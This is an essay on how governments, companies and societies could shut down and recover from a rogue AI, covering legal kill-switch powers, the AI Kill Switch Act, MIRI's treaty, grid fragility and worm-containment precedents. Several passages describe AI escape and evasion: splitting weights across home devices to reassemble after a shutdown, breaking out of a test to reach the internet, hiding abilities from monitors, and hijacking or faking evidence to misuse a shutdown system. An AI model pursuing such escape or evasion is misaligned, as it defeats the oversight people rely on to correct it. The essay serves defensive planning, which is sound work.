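The strongest solar storm on record hit in 1859, before there were power grids. A 2008 report from the US National Academies included an estimate that a comparable storm could damage more than 300 large American transformers and leave 130 million people without power. The cost would be $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, and full recovery would take four to ten years. In 2012 NERC concluded that such a storm would more likely cause a voltage collapse like Quebec's and destroy few transformers. Estimates of the chance of such a storm in any decade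 range from under 2% to about 12%.

NERC's view fits the record better, since the 1989 storm destroyed very few transformers. But that storm was considerably weaker than the one in 1859, and the power companies that NERC regulates would have to pay for extra protection.

Losing even a few dozen large transformers would be serious. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build most of them to order, and in 2025 American buyers waited about two and a half years for one. Stopping an AI with a careful power cut would leave the transformers intact, so the grid could be back within days, whereas using nuclear explosions in space might destroy some of them.

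### Basic needs without electricity or industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models harvests after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. Farmers would soon run short of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Yields of the main crops would be 15% to 37% lower in the first year, while farmers rationed what they had left, and 35% to 48% lower after that. Losses could reach 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas, but most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use less of these supplies.

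Grain diverted from animals could make up for most of these losses, so replacement foods would matter less than in a severe nuclear winter. Moving the food would be harder. Researchers have suggested running trucks on gas made by heating wood, as hundreds of thousands of European vehicles did during the Second World War. They also suggest boiling water over wood fires and sending instructions by shortwave radio. These measures are technically possible, but the researchers mostly assume that people cooperate, and cities might run out of water before anyone had converted many trucks.

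Some countries have kept better fallbacks than others. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain. Switzerland requires companies to hold three to four months of staple foods. Sweden tells households to be ready to manage for a week, with some cash and a radio that works without mains power. Its central bank also set a July 2026 target for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down.

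Spain's central bank now advises households to keep some cash, according to GPA's *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve*. During the blackout, the few cash machines that still worked ran out of notes. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) points out that people in the euro area already hold more cash even though they use it less in shops. But cash is useful only if shops can open, so a generator or a paper price list may matter as much as the notes.

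Other fallbacks are disappearing. British phone companies plan to finish closing the old telephone network by the end of January 2027. Its lines carry power, so a simple handset works during a blackout. The replacement needs an internet router and mains electricity.

### Gruetzemacher's plan for a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a response in three stages. Containment stops the AI from acting freely by cutting off what it needs, such as data centres, networks, power, factories or robots. Threat neutralisation removes the AI or makes it harmless before anyone lifts containment. Recovery repairs the damage done by both the AI and the response.

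The right kind of containment depends on the cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might react to each other too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that already halt trading on stock exchanges. They would cut the connection at a preset limit and be easy to reset. A hostile AI would adapt to each measure, so officials should escalate gradually and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

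The framework also has three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to essential services | Automatic kill switches, limits on what the AI can do | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending other AI after it |
| 1: significant restrictions | National network cuts, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, closing data centres |
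| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across many countries | Cutting off power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

The plan leaves out how to detect an AI and identify the cause. Players in RAND's exercise could not tell an accident from an attack in the first round, so officials might not know which column to use. Circuit breakers also get riskier as they get bigger. Gruetzemacher wants a broken one to disconnect by default. That is sensible for a single company, but in a national breaker a faulty part could cut off the whole country's hospitals. He accepts that automatic shutdowns are mostly unsuitable for Class 2.

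He suggests choosing a class once the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the response would do. That could be far too late. Suppose a shutdown would cost $350 billion and the total damage from the AI doubles every three days. Leaders who waited until the damage reached $350 billion could have acted 12 days earlier, when it was about $22 billion. They should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect the AI to do, even though a forecast is easier to dispute than damage that has already happened.

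### Would preparation make leaders readier to act?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. He recommends preparing food supplies and backup power first. The argument makes sense in theory. In the earlier example of a $20 billion shutdown and $180 billion in damage from waiting, leaders should order a shutdown if the chance of a real threat is above 10%. If preparation cut the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, that threshold would fall to 2.7%.

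Nobody has tested whether real leaders behave this way, and the evidence from similar cases is mixed. Iran's domestic network made long shutdowns easier to bear, and the government has repeatedly imposed them. This supports the claim but also shows that a government may use a less disruptive shutdown against its own people.

The experience of PG&E, California's largest power company, suggests the opposite. In November 2018 it warned customers that it might cut their power during dangerous winds, then decided not to. One of its lines started a fire that killed 85 people, although the planned cut might not have covered that line. The next autumn PG&E cut off more than two million people, many of whom were badly prepared. The company had become more willing to act mainly because it had seen the harm that waiting could do. Similarly, the United States ranked first for pandemic preparedness in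 2019 and still responded slowly to COVID-19.

Preparation therefore seems likely to remove one reason for delay, but leaders also have to believe in the threat. Preparing is worthwhile anyway, because the same food, radios and generators would help after a storm or a war. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds an economic reason to prepare, arguing that countries that cope well with AI accidents might eventually gain more from the technology than those that develop it first.

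Gruetzemacher also thinks a well-prepared society would deter a hostile AI from trying to take over. This claim is more speculative because it depends on the AI's goals and on whether it expects to be replaced soon anyway.

### How defenders contained Conficker but couldn't remove it

Conficker shows that a computer worm can be much harder to remove than to contain. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm turned off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, so infected machines could not easily repair themselves.

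Each machine infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, and the worm's creators needed to register only one of them to control the infected machines. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed a working group to register or block every address first. The creators then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), these addresses were spread across 110 top-level domains, such as .com and national domains. The group had less than three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries.

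The group mostly succeeded. Conficker's creators updated nearly a million machines despite the group's efforts, but they never got control of the whole network. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US government, found that members considered preventing that control their biggest success and not cleaning the infected machines their biggest failure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after the outbreak, even though its creators had long since abandoned it. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about ten years to fall to 10,000. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast infections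 declined. Internet providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were infected again soon after cleaning their machines.

Some infections remain today. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes old industrial computers that companies can't easily clean or switch off because their operations depend on them. Investigators often find 10 to 70 different worms on a single site's network.

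People would probably try harder to remove a dangerous AI than they did to remove Conficker, a worm that had stopped doing much. But Conficker was easier to contain, because it had to fetch instructions from addresses that defenders could predict. Defenders used the same weakness against Badbox, malicious software found on cheap Android devices such as television boxes. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that defenders have redirected the traffic of nearly three million of these devices away from criminals. Copies of an AI might not have this weakness, because they could carry their own instructions and contact each other directly.

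Mozi, a worm that infects routers and video recorders, spreads without a central server. In 2023 somebody sent the infected devices a program that deleted the worm. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day about two years later, similar to some counts from before the deletion. Many devices still had the old security holes, so the surviving copies could infect them again. Copies of a rogue AI that survived a hunter/killer AI could reinfect devices in the same way.

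### A safe order for reconnecting

After a shutdown, officials would want to restore the most important services first and the hardest machines to check last. A sensible order would be:

1. Restore power, water and emergency calls, using networks that carry nothing else.
2. Reconnect hospitals, banks and food and fuel companies to each other, after technicians have reinstalled their software from clean copies and fixed the known holes.
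3. Start data centres in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", which would allow only checks until staff were satisfied that the AI was gone.
4. Reopen the links between regions, with close monitoring.
5. Let home devices back on if they have the fix, and keep the rest disconnected.

Technicians would have to deliver many of the fixes by hand while the networks were down. The Conficker worm could spread on USB drives, so technicians would need drives that an infected computer couldn't write to. They would also need clean copies of the software made before the outbreak, and a list of which machines mattered most. Many websites' digital certificates last 90 days and are renewed when about 30 days remain, so some would expire during a month offline and stop secure connections from working.

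Officials would also have to wait between steps. If one surviving copy doubled every three days and monitors noticed the AI only at about 1,000 copies, detection would take 30 days. Waiting that long after each of the first four steps would take four months. Monitors that could detect the AI at 32 copies would cut this to two months, and the time saved could be worth far more than the monitoring cost.

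Waiting would not reveal a copy that stayed inactive. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program finds reports that the shutdown is ending, it reassembles the AI. The 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's test would need only 119 megabytes on each of 1,000 devices, which few owners would notice. The AI would first have to break into all those devices, but a worm might already have done that.

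The surest remedy would be to replace the infected equipment or leave it disconnected for good. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the AI had already come close to causing an existential catastrophe. If they reconnected the equipment while still unsure it was clean, they would need to keep the staff, backup radios and fuel from the first shutdown ready for a second.

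## Who could order a shutdown and who would comply

All of these plans depend on somebody having the authority to order a shutdown and on companies obeying. Many governments have wide powers over their own networks, but nobody has the authority to order a worldwide shutdown. Lawmakers created most of the national powers with wars and riots in mind.

### What an American president could close

The main American power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. It treats radio and wires differently:

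| | Radio stations, including phone masts | Wires and cables |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim first | War, a threat of war, a disaster or any other national emergency | A war or threat of war involving the United States |
| How long a closure can last | No stated limit | Until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress stops it sooner |

A rogue AI is not a country, so the president would have to argue that it amounted to a threat of war before closing an internet provider's cables. Closing phone masts would be legally easier but less useful, because data centres connect by cable.

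Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when wires carried telephone calls and telegrams. Many people now read it as an "internet kill switch", according to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit the power. According to the summary, nobody could use it to turn off the whole internet, but a president could order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely. It is less clear that the section covers the computers inside a data centre as well as the cables leading to it.

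A company that refused an order would face a fine of at most $5,000. Its executives might worry more about the penalties for individuals, which include up to a year in prison, or 20 years for anyone who meant to harm the United States.

No president has used section 706 in modern times, so the first order to close an internet provider would probably end up in court. The section requires the government to pay for facilities it takes over, but apparently not for those it merely closes, which would give companies another reason to sue. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) claims that no president has ever used the section, but that seems to be wrong, since the notes to the U.S. Code list an order of 10 December 1941 on the control of radio stations.

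The president might also be able to order a shutdown under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, according to Lawfare. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, and LawAI describes it as largely untested. It is meant to direct supplies to where the government needs them, so using it to stop a company's computers would stretch that purpose.

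### Britain, the European Union and China

British law applies more easily to a rogue AI. The Communications Act 2003 lets ministers tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a company's right to run a network if necessary for public safety or national security, even in peacetime. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can also make emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. No government has ever used those emergency powers, even during COVID-19.

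No EU institution can order a network shutdown, because national security is the responsibility of each member state. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. But these powers do not cover internet providers.

European courts may also object to national shutdowns. France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia for about two weeks during riots in May 2024. France's highest administrative court ruled in April 2025 that the block was unlawful, partly because the government had set no end date and had not tried milder measures first.

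China could probably act fastest. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the central government temporarily restrict communications in a region to protect national security or public order. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months. Three state-owned companies carry nearly all of the country's international traffic. On 20 August 2025, China's filtering system disrupted the standard channel for secure web traffic in and out of the country for 74 minutes, according to researchers at GFW Report. They could not tell whether this was a test or a mistake.

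China's control over its borders would not stop an AI already in Chinese data centres. The government would have to give separate orders to the companies that run them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power to shut down AI systems instead of networks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

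The bill would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful models, cut off particular users and shut the models down completely. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these events had occurred:

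- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

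A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Breaking the bill's general rules would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

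An important gap in the bill is that companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If the number of copies of a rogue AI doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The Secretary could act sooner only after learning of the incident some other way.

The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which would be strange for a law passed in response to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But they would still have to explain how a model counted as offered to others when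 nobody outside OpenAI could use it.

FindLaw also doubts that the bill could stop an AI that had already escaped. The bill would be most useful earlier, while the company still controlled the hardware. One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, makes the fair point in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that even at that stage, no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system.

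### Why no kill-switch law has passed

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a version that would leave the decision to companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul did so.

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. The next day Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul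 clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Paul's example is a good objection to a vague requirement covering all advanced AI. It is a weaker objection to the House bill, which covers only a few very expensive systems and requires officials to consider backups for services that depend on them. Kennedy's bill has a different weakness, because it would leave the decision to stop a model to the company least willing to stop it.

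In September, the British government also rejected calls for a kill switch, arguing that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). A British switch couldn't stop an AI running in Virginia, but it could stop copies in British data centres, and any worldwide shutdown would need many countries to be able to do the same in theirs.

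In late November the House bill was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new one meets on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. He becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus that day and expects his party's new majority to hold more votes on AI. He also plans to publish a broader bill on AI safety and testing before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). Any bill would still have to pass the Senate, and Kennedy told Fox News that his Republican colleagues there had "no appetite" for regulation. For now, an American official trying to stop a rogue AI would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

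### If twelve networks had to act

If a shutdown needed twelve large networks in different countries to act, and each had an independent 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all twelve would do so would be 0.9^12, or about 28%.

The result is very different if the shutdown can succeed without some of them. To find the chance that at least nine act, add the chances of exactly nine, ten, eleven and twelve:

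8.5% + 23.0% + 37.7% + 28.2% = 97.4%

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance that each network acts in time | All 12 act | At least 9 act | At least 8 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 49% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 7% | 19% |

Designing a shutdown that can tolerate three or four refusals would therefore help much more than making each network a little more reliable. Increasing each network's chance of acting from 90% to 95% would raise the chance that all twelve act to only 54%.

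Eight might be enough to slow the copying of large models between continents, but stopping the copies from exchanging short messages would take nearly all twelve.

The calculation also assumes that the networks decide independently. If five of them were in countries that followed China's lead, and China refused, at most seven would act. If China had a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting eight networks would be at most about 60%, however reliable the individual companies were. The same would apply if five networks followed the United States, so persuading one hesitant government could matter more than signing up several more companies.

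### Why a government might stay online

A government could believe a shutdown was worthwhile and still refuse to go first. Suppose a shutdown would cost each of two rival countries $100 billion and stopping the AI would save each $500 billion, but the shutdown would stop the AI only if both took part. If they trusted each other to take part, each would gain $400 billion overall, but a country that shut down alone would lose $100 billion.

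If nothing else were at stake, each should shut down if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that the other would. Now suppose that a country that stayed online while its rival was offline would gain $200 billion at the rival's expense, perhaps through trade or spying. If q is the chance that the rival shuts down, the average results in billions of dollars are:

- Shutting down: 400q − 300(1 − q)
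- Staying online: 200q

Shutting down is now better only if q is above 60%, so each government would need to be fairly confident that the other would shut down too, even though both would be much better off acting together. These figures are invented, but the problem is real, and it gets worse if each government knows the other is doing the same calculation.

Acting in stages could help. The two countries could disconnect a few cables for an hour, each check that the other had done the same, and then go further. They would need several kinds of measurement to check this, as Iran's shutdowns showed. Stages also take time, so the countries would have to agree on them before a crisis.

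A government might also doubt the evidence. The best proof that an AI was out of control could come from spying or secret hacking tools, which intelligence agencies would be reluctant to reveal. Chinese officials might see an American request to disconnect as preparation for an attack, especially if an American company had built the AI. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese request.

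A country that relied on AI to run its hospitals, banks or armed forces would lose more from a shutdown. It could reduce that loss by keeping older systems as backups, but the countries furthest ahead in AI have a commercial reason to replace those systems quickly. These countries' cooperation would matter most because they also have most of the hardware.

### What the United States and China have agreed

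In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could keep one country from mistaking a rogue AI for an enemy attack, and players in RAND's exercise had wanted one.

But a channel only carries messages, and nuclear hotlines have shown that the other side may not answer. To make it useful, the two governments would need to agree on:

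- who is on duty at any hour, and who can speak for the government
- what evidence to send, such as samples of the AI's code and the addresses of infected machines
- how each side can check the other's claims without revealing its secrets
- which limited steps both would take while they investigated.

They have not announced any such details. Regular practice with invented incidents would be a cheap way to find out what was missing.

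The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China, in its account of the talks, said both countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

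The US and Chinese governments both describe loss of control as a shared problem, which is encouraging. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the latest talks at least extended an existing idea. But neither government has publicly promised to shut anything down at the other's request. A deal between them would also leave out other countries whose companies run parts of the internet's core, such as France and India.

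### MIRI's off switch

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development and use around the world. They mainly want to stop companies from building an uncontrollable AI, because they doubt that anyone could shut one down afterwards.

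In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis set out what this would take. Governments would have to:

1. Find the world's AI chips, using sales records, inspections and perhaps chips that report their location.
2. Move most of them into a limited number of registered data centres, where officials could shut them down quickly.
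3. Monitor what the chips are doing, so that inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden training.
4. Track the factories that make new chips and the specialised equipment they need.
5. Keep the weights of dangerous models, and the methods for building them, from spreading.

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead in putting these ideas into practice. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

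An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and might manage 40% of that during training. Sixteen of them would therefore need:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) = about 156 million seconds, or five years

A group small enough to escape registration would therefore take too long to break the training limit. But it could run a model that somebody else had trained. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 13 H100s, and the model from Palisade's test needs only two. The treaty would do more to prevent dangerous new models than to catch copies of existing ones.

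Critics doubt that governments could enforce such a treaty. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even 10,000 smuggled chips would make 625 groups of 16. Better training methods could also let developers build the same model with less computing power, so the limit would have to keep falling. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, but research would be much harder to police than buildings, and the restrictions would interfere with scientists' freedom to publish.

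The hardest case is a powerful country that leaves the treaty or cheats. The draft allows members to respond with measures up to sabotage and military force, but attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war.

MIRI's best reply is that AI hardware is unusually easy to control at its source. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Large data centres are also difficult to hide because they use so much power. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligent AI would kill everyone would enforce the rules out of self-interest, just as they avoid nuclear war. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether leaders will come to believe this, and few seem to believe it now.

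Some parts of the plan would be useful without a treaty. A national register of AI chips would help investigators find a rogue AI's hardware, and inspectors already familiar with a data centre would know how to turn it off. Both measures seem worth taking even if a government thinks MIRI is far too pessimistic.

### What companies could do together

Companies could share warnings faster than governments could. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about security holes, threats and worrying AI abilities.

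Investigators found the source of the Hugging Face break-in only once two companies compared evidence. But the leading companies do not appear to have published any joint plan for acting on shared evidence, whether by shutting down their models or by searching their data centres for a rogue AI. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

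The repair of the Domain Name System in 2008 is an encouraging precedent. Early that year, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to trick name servers into saving false addresses, which could send someone who typed in a bank's name to a criminal's site. Servers verified a reply by checking a number with only 65,536 possible values, and Kaminsky could keep guessing until he got it right.

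On 31 March, 16 experts met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. On 8 July, Microsoft, Cisco and many other suppliers released updates together. The updates made servers also vary the port, or numbered channel, they used for each request. An attacker now had to guess both numbers, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion.

The group kept the details secret for more than three months, but the details leaked 13 days after the fix was released, when many servers still lacked it. In the first few days after the release, 86% of the people who used Kaminsky's online test had a vulnerable server. More than two weeks after the release, the figure was 52%.

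Rival companies can therefore trust each other with a dangerous secret and act on the same day. But in that case each company wanted to release the fix anyway, each update worked even if other companies were late, and they had 99 days to prepare. A shutdown would cost each company money, might fail if others refused, and would probably have to happen within hours.

A joint emergency plan could remove some of those difficulties. Companies could agree in advance to pause the same kinds of work for the same length of time, so that none would lose customers to a rival by pausing. They could also practise shutdowns and exchange the names of people who can stop a model at any hour. The informal groups that repaired the DNS and later contained the Conficker worm worked partly because their members already knew each other. Governments would have to make clear that a joint pause was legal, since competition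 authorities are usually suspicious of rivals who agree to withdraw products together.

### The case against a shutdown power

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposes government shutdowns because they harm people, economies and the network itself. Access Now, which counted the 313 shutdowns in 2025, considers blanket shutdowns disproportionate whatever reason a government gives. Both organisations are mainly concerned with governments that silence protesters or hide abuses, and the record of past shutdowns supports that concern. A government that built a faster way to disconnect its people in case of a rogue AI could also use it against protesters.

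Democracies could also abuse the power. Writing in JURIST, the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce objects that section 706 does not define "war" or "national emergency", and worries that a president could threaten to close networks that carried unwelcome news. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that under the House bill the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The bill's definition of loss of control adds to the risk of abuse, because it covers any goal that a developer did not intend, which might include many ordinary faults. The suspension of Fable in June showed that officials can force a model offline within hours on evidence that its developer disputes.

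Paul has been fairly consistent about this. Before he blocked Kennedy's bill, he joined a bipartisan group of senators who wanted to amend section 706, according to Gigafact.

A shutdown system would also be a target for criminals and hostile governments, as Nvidia warned about kill switches in chips. The faster and more automatic the system, the more damage someone could do with one stolen password. A rogue AI might also use it, either by taking it over or by faking evidence to trick officials into disconnecting the people trying to stop it.

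Supporters can reply that governments already have broad powers, so clearer and narrower ones might make abuse less likely. The bill described by the Office of Rep. Eshoo would have allowed a shutdown only in response to an imminent and specific threat to life or national security. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would then have lapsed after another 48 hours unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of its minority party. The government would have had to compensate internet providers and their customers.

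These limits are sensible for most emergencies but might not suit a rogue AI. Members of Congress would have to reach Washington and vote while many phones and booking systems were down, and cleaning infected machines would take much longer than two days. The bill would let congressional leaders extend the deadline, but they would need a way to reach each other to do so.

The objections of the Internet Society and Access Now apply much more strongly to cutting networks than to stopping one company's model. Losing the model would inconvenience its users, but they could still read the news, call their families and organise a protest. On balance, there is a good case for narrow powers over AI companies and data centres, with quick court review, but a weak one for a new general power to disconnect the public. Such a power would be easy to abuse and might not stop the AI.

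Requiring several people to approve an order would reduce the risk of abuse, but could cause a fatal delay if they all had to agree. The calculation for the twelve networks suggests a compromise. Suppose that five officials each have a 90% chance of approving a justified order in time, and a 10% chance of approving an improper one:

| Who must approve | Justified order goes through | Improper order goes through |
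|---|---|---|
| One particular official | 90% | 10% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from any three of the five officials is more reliable and safer than trusting one person, but only if the officials judge independently. If the same president could dismiss all five, they would probably all approve the same improper order, so at least some should be judges, members of the opposition or technical experts with secure jobs.
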